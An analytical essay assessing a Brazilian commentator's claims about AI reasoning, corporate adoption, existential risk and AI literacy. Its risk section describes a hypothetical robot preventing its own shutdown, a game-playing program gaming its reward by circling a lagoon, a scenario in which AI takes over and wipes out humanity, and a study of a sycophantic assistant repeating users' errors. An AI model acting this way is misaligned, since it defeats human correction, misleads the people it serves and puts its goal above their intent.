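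Fortes and Cocco, who work in Brazil on philosophy and social history, argue that AI's acceleration is hardest to deny in mathematics, because mathematical results have to withstand proof and correction. One of their examples is a problem that Paul Erdős and two colleagues posed in 1966. Liam Price, a 23-year-old without advanced training in mathematics, gave it to GPT-5.4 Pro. One specialist called the raw answer quite poor, but it contained an idea that experts had not applied to the problem. Mathematicians including Terence Tao corrected the answer and built a longer paper on it.

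Fortes and Cocco add that such cases do not prove that AI thinks like a human mathematician or makes discoveries on its own. The first caution still holds, but the second has weakened since they wrote, because mathematicians who had not yet understood the October proofs can hardly have fixed them.

### Failures on easy questions

The models that produce new mathematics also make mistakes that most people would not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 86%. Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time on independent tries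 gets four in a row right 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89). The lower figure is still the relevant one for anyone who hands a routine decision to a machine, because they need it to be right every time.

This is good evidence for Kaufman's warning about delegation and weaker evidence for her claim about reasoning. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had gotten wrong, so it concentrates on known weaknesses. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and only eight of the 544 questions concern causes and counterfactuals.

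### World models and bodies

Kaufman attributes such failures to AI's lack of bodily experience of the physical world. In the February article, she writes that people acquire common sense by constantly dealing with new situations, while language models have only data. She is therefore interested in world models, which are internal representations of how an environment behaves that a system can use to predict the results of actions. Researchers hope to build systems that learn such models by observation, somewhat as a child does, and test a hypothesis internally before acting on it.

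She has doubts about this approach too. She asks whose common sense would go into the models, since cultures and generations see the world differently, and whether the models would predict very unusual events. She also wonders how a manager could trust a simulation whose assumptions are at least as obscure as those of today's systems.

The visual errors in Humanity's First Exam fit her account fairly well, especially because extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. But a system can have a world model without having a body. AlphaGo had an exact model of its small world because its developers supplied the rules of Go. The language models that Chen and colleagues tested had no bodies either, but they ran experiments on simulated greenhouses.

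Pearl, too, emphasizes experiment. A baby in a crib, he says, plays with its toys until it knows which ones make a noise. When his interviewer suggested a robot that did the same and fed the results to a language model, Pearl accepted that it might make discoveries, and immediately worried about how people would control it. He also told Mackenzie that people can learn a lot about causes from books, so a lack of direct experience can't be a complete barrier.

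### Birds and airplanes

Feynman's remark about airplanes and birds works against Kaufman's stronger claims, because airplanes fly without flapping their wings. Similarly, a neural network may work differently from a brain, but that doesn't show that it cannot reason.

Kaufman's wording is often careful on this point. She writes that neural networks do not emulate human reasoning, which few people would dispute. The introduction printed with her essay makes a much bigger claim, referring to systems that neither reason nor understand the world. Someone could defend that claim by defining reasoning as what happens in human heads, but then it would be true by definition and would not help us judge which decisions to trust a machine with.

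A different mechanism does matter when it leads to different mistakes. The Brazilian philosophers Barth and Ribeiro (2025), in *A colonização do juízo pelo cálculo* ("Reckoning's colonization of judgment"), argue that AI may match the results of human judgment in many situations without reaching them in the same way. For example, certain patterns on a T-shirt can stop a facial recognition program from detecting the face above it. They think the main difference lies in the sense of what is relevant. Someone who wants to nail up a decoration but has no hammer may realize that a paperweight will do, although its weight had not mattered until then.

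Barth and Ribeiro do not think computation can reproduce the human form of this ability. Their argument may underestimate systems that now solve mathematical problems in unexpected ways, but the T-shirt example holds up well. An employer who knows what mistakes human analysts make cannot assume that a program with the same test scores will make the same ones.

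## Exaggerated promises, exaggerated fears and the case for AI literacy

Kaufman thinks salesmen and alarmists both overrate AI. She backs her criticism of the business world with survey figures, and later surveys mostly support it. Her case against the alarmists is weaker. Her remedy for both kinds of exaggeration is AI literacy, which sounds sensible but did not clearly improve people's decisions in a recent experiment.

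### What companies get from AI

In her February 2026 article, Kaufman describes a wide gap between the enthusiasm at executive forums and what happens inside organizations. She cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 88% of organizations reported using AI in at least one function, but about two thirds were still experimenting or running pilots. She blames executives who, under pressure from boards and shareholders, put narrative ahead of substance. She writes that this leads to pilots that never expand and projects that make headlines without measurably raising productivity.

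She reports the survey accurately but leaves out its more positive findings. According to McKinsey's summary, *The state of AI in 2025* (2025), 64% of respondents said AI was enabling their innovation, and respondents also reported savings and extra revenue from particular uses. However, only 39% reported any effect on their organization's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes, roughly its operating profit).

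McKinsey repeated the survey in May and June 2026 with 1,719 participants. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) shows wider use of AI but no wider effect on profit.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations using AI in at least one function | 88% | 89% |
| Of those, experimenting | 32% | 22% |
| Of those, running pilots | 30% | 34% |
| Of those, scaling AI across the enterprise | 38% | 44% |
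| Respondents reporting any effect on EBIT | 39% | 37% |

Any positive contribution counts toward the 37%, however small. Only about 6% of respondents credited AI with at least 5% of EBIT and called its impact significant. Yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive. Both can be true, because an analyst who finishes a report in four hours instead of six still draws the same salary, so profit rises only if she does something valuable with the other two hours. AI also costs money, and about a fifth of respondents said operating costs were limiting their use of it. People may also overestimate how much it helps them.

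Kaufman is right about the gap, but these figures can't show that executives were seeking publicity, and she names no company that was. A company that tries ten uses of AI and keeps two may have run the pilots to find out which uses work.

Kaufman still considers AI the most powerful technology of the day, but she thinks it gives mediocre results when managers treat it as ordinary software, hand it to the IT department and leave the business running as before. In her view, they then blame AI for a bad adoption strategy. McKinsey's best performers do differ from the rest in that they redesign their workflows instead of adding AI to existing ones. But McKinsey sells advice on redesigning work, and Kaufman's own warnings about correlation apply here, because well-run companies may be better both at redesigning work and at making money.

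Kaufman also blames the technology. She calls it immature, says its results are often inconsistent, and argues that it cannot reason about causes. The remedy depends on whether the fault lies with managers or the technology. If managers are misusing a capable system, reorganizing the work should help, but if the system is unreliable, reorganizing around it could make matters worse. A company could test this by giving the same system to two similar teams and redesigning the work of only one.

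The best evidence of exaggeration in McKinsey's surveys concerns jobs, and Kaufman wrote too early to use it. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organization's head count over the following year. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that only 14% of respondents in 2026 said this had happened. The two groups may not come from the same companies, but the difference is large. Managers have not become more cautious, since 39% now expect a reduction in the coming year. Employers can take such a forecast as a promise of savings, while workers can take it as a threat to their jobs.

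### Existential risk as speculation

Kaufman argues against the alarmists in her 2025 essay, *Entre utopias, distopias e o que realmente importa*. She draws the idea of existential risk mainly from two philosophers. Nick Bostrom describes a superintelligence that shapes the future according to its own motivations and eliminates humans because they might threaten it. Toby Ord counts both extinction and an unrecoverable collapse of civilization as existential risks, and classes AI with pandemics among the risks of the future. Kaufman replies that they are speculating about machines that match or surpass human intelligence, and that there is no scientific evidence that developers will manage to build them. She also notes that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation.

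Minsky's mistake is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of when machines will reach human level, but it is little reason to think they never will, and it is irrelevant to how dangerous they would be if they did.

Two of Kaufman's other historical examples support the people she criticizes. She writes that Alan Turing apparently did not associate his optimism about thinking machines with an existential risk. But in a 1951 lecture Turing said that at some stage we should expect the machines "to take control". She also repeats Bostrom's example of the atomic bomb, which some physicists feared might start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and notes that this did not happen at Hiroshima or Nagasaki. But the physicists raised the question before the first test, in July 1945, and did calculations to rule it out. They were right to check, even though they too were speculating about a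 future device.

Kaufman's view of regulation also gives a reason to study some dangers before there is firm evidence for them. She accepts the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology may be hard to control by the time such evidence exists.

### What the 2016 survey measured

Kaufman writes that Ord bases his inclusion of AI on a 2016 survey of researchers from two leading machine-learning conferences. In her account, 21% responded, and 50% of those believed that artificial general intelligence would arrive within 45 years. This is a misreading of the result. Katja Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey and published it as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), asked each respondent for probabilities and combined the answers into a single forecast. It gave a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

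For example, suppose five researchers put the chance that such machines will arrive within 45 years at 90%, 80%, 40%, 30% and 10%. The average is 50%, although only two of the five think it more likely than not. If all five had answered 50%, the average would be the same, but none would "believe" in their arrival in Kaufman's sense.

Her claim that the survey is fragile is better supported. Most of the researchers did not reply, and the forecasts depended heavily on the wording. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, the combined forecast for a 50% chance was 122 years instead of 45. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should have been fairly close. The survey was also old by the time Kaufman discussed it. Grace and colleagues had repeated it in 2023, and the date for a 50% chance on the task question had moved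 up to 2047.

However, Ord's concern doesn't depend much on exactly when highly capable systems will arrive, so a bad forecast doesn't resolve it. His main argument is that nobody knows how to make such systems reliably pursue what people want.

### Harm without humanlike thought

Kaufman's main reason for calm is that current systems neither reason as people do nor understand the world. People who take the risk seriously can accept this and still worry. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the textbook authors whose definitions Kaufman discusses, gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so preventing that helps it complete the task, even if it has no fear of death. The argument only requires a system that is good at finding ways to achieve a goal.

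Even a very simple program can pursue its goal in a way its developers never intended. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained one to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They rewarded it for its score, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the program scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

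The case counts against Kaufman's statement in the 2025 essay that current systems are restricted to purposes their developers define. The researchers wanted a program that would win races, but they had defined its goal as a score. Kaufman could fairly reply that the program didn't understand what a race is, but that was part of the problem, because a person would probably have realized what the researchers wanted.

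People who expect AI to cause something far worse than a burning boat in a video game, such as human extinction, are relying on forecasts about more capable systems. The best known is probably "AI 2027", a scenario published in 2025 by a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. In it, AI takes over AI research in 2027 and soon becomes far more capable than people. In one of the two endings, it wipes out humanity.

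Kaufman could fairly compare the group's story with Minsky's prediction, since a detailed story about the future is not evidence that it will happen. But the group set its story only a few years ahead, so calling the danger "future" is less reassuring than it was when that future was 45 years away.

Careless delegation, the present danger that worries Kaufman, is also real, and the two dangers overlap. The more tasks people delegate to a system and the less they check its work, the more damage it can do if it pursues a goal in a way nobody intended.

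### Science fiction and the press

Kaufman thinks fears of a dystopian future persist partly because science fiction has shaped the popular imagination and partly because people fear a powerful and obscure technology. She makes this point in half a sentence of the 2025 essay and gives no example of a film or a news report. In the title of a column in her 2022 book, she says that science fiction is not alone in building the dystopian image of AI, but the title doesn't identify who else is responsible. Her criticism of media imagery is therefore less well documented than her criticism of executives.

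Sayad (2023), whose master's research Kaufman supervised, goes further. In *Inteligência artificial e pensamento crítico* ("Artificial intelligence and critical thinking"), a book based on that research, he calls science fiction's picture of AI the worst possible place to start. He makes an exception for Arthur C. Clarke, who separated AI from a robotic or humanlike body. In Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 has the goal of taking a mission to Jupiter and kills nearly the whole crew to achieve it. This story is quite close to Russell's argument about the coffee robot.

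People who campaign about the dangers of AI also dislike the usual imagery. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned on these dangers for about a decade, complains that every early article about its work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". A killer robot is easy to laugh at, so it may well have made the institute's concerns look sillier than they were, but showing that the Terminator is unrealistic doesn't address those concerns.

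### Literacy for staff, "evangelization" for executives

In her June 2026 article, Kaufman divides AI training into two kinds. Employees in every department need literacy so that they can supervise the systems at each stage of a process and assess the risks. For top executives, she recommends "evangelization", meaning that they should understand the nature of AI, especially that its output is probabilistic.

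She explains that the word comes from the Greek for good news, and one definition she quotes is defending a cause in order to convert people. She and others agreed on the two terms at the launch of the Builders Club, an initiative by the software company Oracle to bring together Brazilian AI startups. Oracle and the startups have an obvious reason to want executives converted, since they sell AI products, but it is less clear why a critic of hype would want this.

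Kaufman's advice to executives is much more sober than the word "evangelization". She wants them to set up solid governance and monitor risks continuously. They should begin by finding out which tasks AI improves, include the risks when they calculate the return on investment, and judge productivity by results instead of by the number of tokens used. An executive who followed this advice might well turn some projects down. "Literacy" would describe it well, whereas "evangelization" suggests that the decision to adopt AI has already been made.

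Her contrast between deterministic software and probabilistic AI also needs care. A language model set to always pick the top-ranked token is practically deterministic, and it can give the same wrong answer every time. Executives most need to know how often the answers are wrong, and they can't learn that from whether the answers vary.

Kaufman supports her case for training with two surveys. According to Prosci, 63% of the challenges in implementing AI come from human factors. Google Cloud found that 64% of executives felt an urgent need to adopt generative AI, while more than half admitted that their organizations lacked critical skills. Prosci sells training in managing organizational change, and Google Cloud sells AI services, so both companies benefit if executives act on these figures. The figures may still be right, but Kaufman, who accuses the AI industry of exploiting humanlike language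 to keep users engaged, could have been equally suspicious of them.

She has also changed her emphasis. In February she called the systems' inability to explain why things happen a key problem that diagnoses rarely mention. In June she wrote that adopting AI is essentially a human challenge, not a technological one. Training can help people cope with a flawed tool, but it can't enable the tool to explain why things happen.

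### What she proposes for schools

Kaufman is less specific about schools and citizens. In her preface to Sayad's book, she describes an education community divided between banning ChatGPT and using it. She notes that research on AI in education concentrates on student data privacy, and asks for a broader approach that would prepare schools to handle ambiguity and help governments make policy. She doesn't set out a curriculum. In the 2025 essay, she gives citizens the large task of deciding whether AI should be used in every domain and whether high-risk uses are justified.

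Her preface also contains a good example of what a school might teach. An American professor, Darren Hick, suspected that a student had used ChatGPT, and a detection program put the probability that AI had written the text at 99.9%. Kaufman writes that the software confirmed the suspicion. The student confessed, so the suspicion was correct, but Kaufman trusts the program's figure too much, because OpenAI had built the detector to recognize text from GPT-2, a much older model.

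A fairly accurate AI detector can still mislead a teacher who uses it on everyone. Suppose AI wrote 50 of 1,000 essays, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the other 950. It will flag 45 AI-written essays and 19 honest ones, so about 30% of the flagged students are innocent. A teacher who understands this would treat the result as a reason to talk to the student.

Brazilian schools could offer many more such lessons. In *IA generativa no ensino de artigo de opinião* ("Generative AI in teaching the opinion article"), Vieira, Severiano and colleagues cite a 2024 national survey of upper-secondary students who use the internet. Seven in ten used generative AI for school research, but only 32% said their school had told them how to use it. The education ministry has since issued guidance on curricula and ethical use in *Inteligência Artificial na Educação Básica* (Menezes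 and Ariza, 2026).

Vieira and colleagues tried out eight workshops with 21 students, mostly aged 14 or 15, at a public school in Limeira, São Paulo state. Their project drew on Kaufman, among others. The students wrote opinion articles with and without AI and debated whether AI development should stop. In one workshop they filled a cardboard box, the "CaixaGPT", with their own answers to a teacher's questions, then examined how the box's "responses" came from those answers. The exercise was meant to show that AI works by patterns and statistics, not human understanding.

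The box is a clever way to explain bias, since it contains only what this particular class put in. But it represents AI as a store of saved answers, much as Santaella and Kaufman did in their account of ChatGPT. Students could come to expect a chatbot to be reliable whenever its data included the right answer.

### Whether literacy improves judgment

Kaufman relies on human supervisors to notice when AI is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI advice, participants were only slightly able to tell correct advice from wrong advice. The advice was correct in 75% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, which means they rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice.

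Their supervision lowered accuracy. Participants followed correct advice in 54.2% of trials, and even if they had decided correctly every time they rejected wrong advice, they would have been right in only 63.9%. Accepting all the advice would have made them right in 75%. Richer interfaces did not help them tell good advice from bad. Specialists in their own field may do better, but a company can't assume that having a person supervise an AI system makes its decisions safer.

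It seems reasonable to expect education to help. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends teaching users how AI systems work, what they can do and where they fail, so that people can better decide when to rely on them. Because a benchmark score of 85% means little to an ordinary user, it also suggests giving people simple reports of how a model is likely to behave. Such a report would probably help a supervisor more than an explanation of neural networks, because it could identify the kinds of cases that need checking.

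*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) tested an AI literacy lesson. Participants ranked items in survival scenarios with advice from an AI assistant, before and after the intervention. Neither the condition they were in nor the time of the test significantly predicted the accuracy of their final rankings (all p-values were above 0.44, so chance alone could easily produce differences this large). This result doesn't support the idea that some teaching about AI will make people noticeably better at working with it, though the experiment may have missed a small benefit and a longer course might achieve more.

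The assistant contributed to the problem by going along with its users, a tendency the title calls "sycophancy." The more of a participant's mistakes it repeated, the worse its advice was. Kaufman wants AI to be a partner to human experts, but an assistant that repeats an expert's mistakes is unlikely to catch them.

Participants who began with better rankings received better advice and finished with better rankings. Each additional point of initial accuracy was associated with advice about 0.48 points better and a final result about 0.41 points better. This is again a correlation, and the experiment did not compare lessons about AI with lessons about survival. Still, the result suggests that a doctor who supervises a diagnostic program may depend more on knowing medicine than on knowing how the program works.
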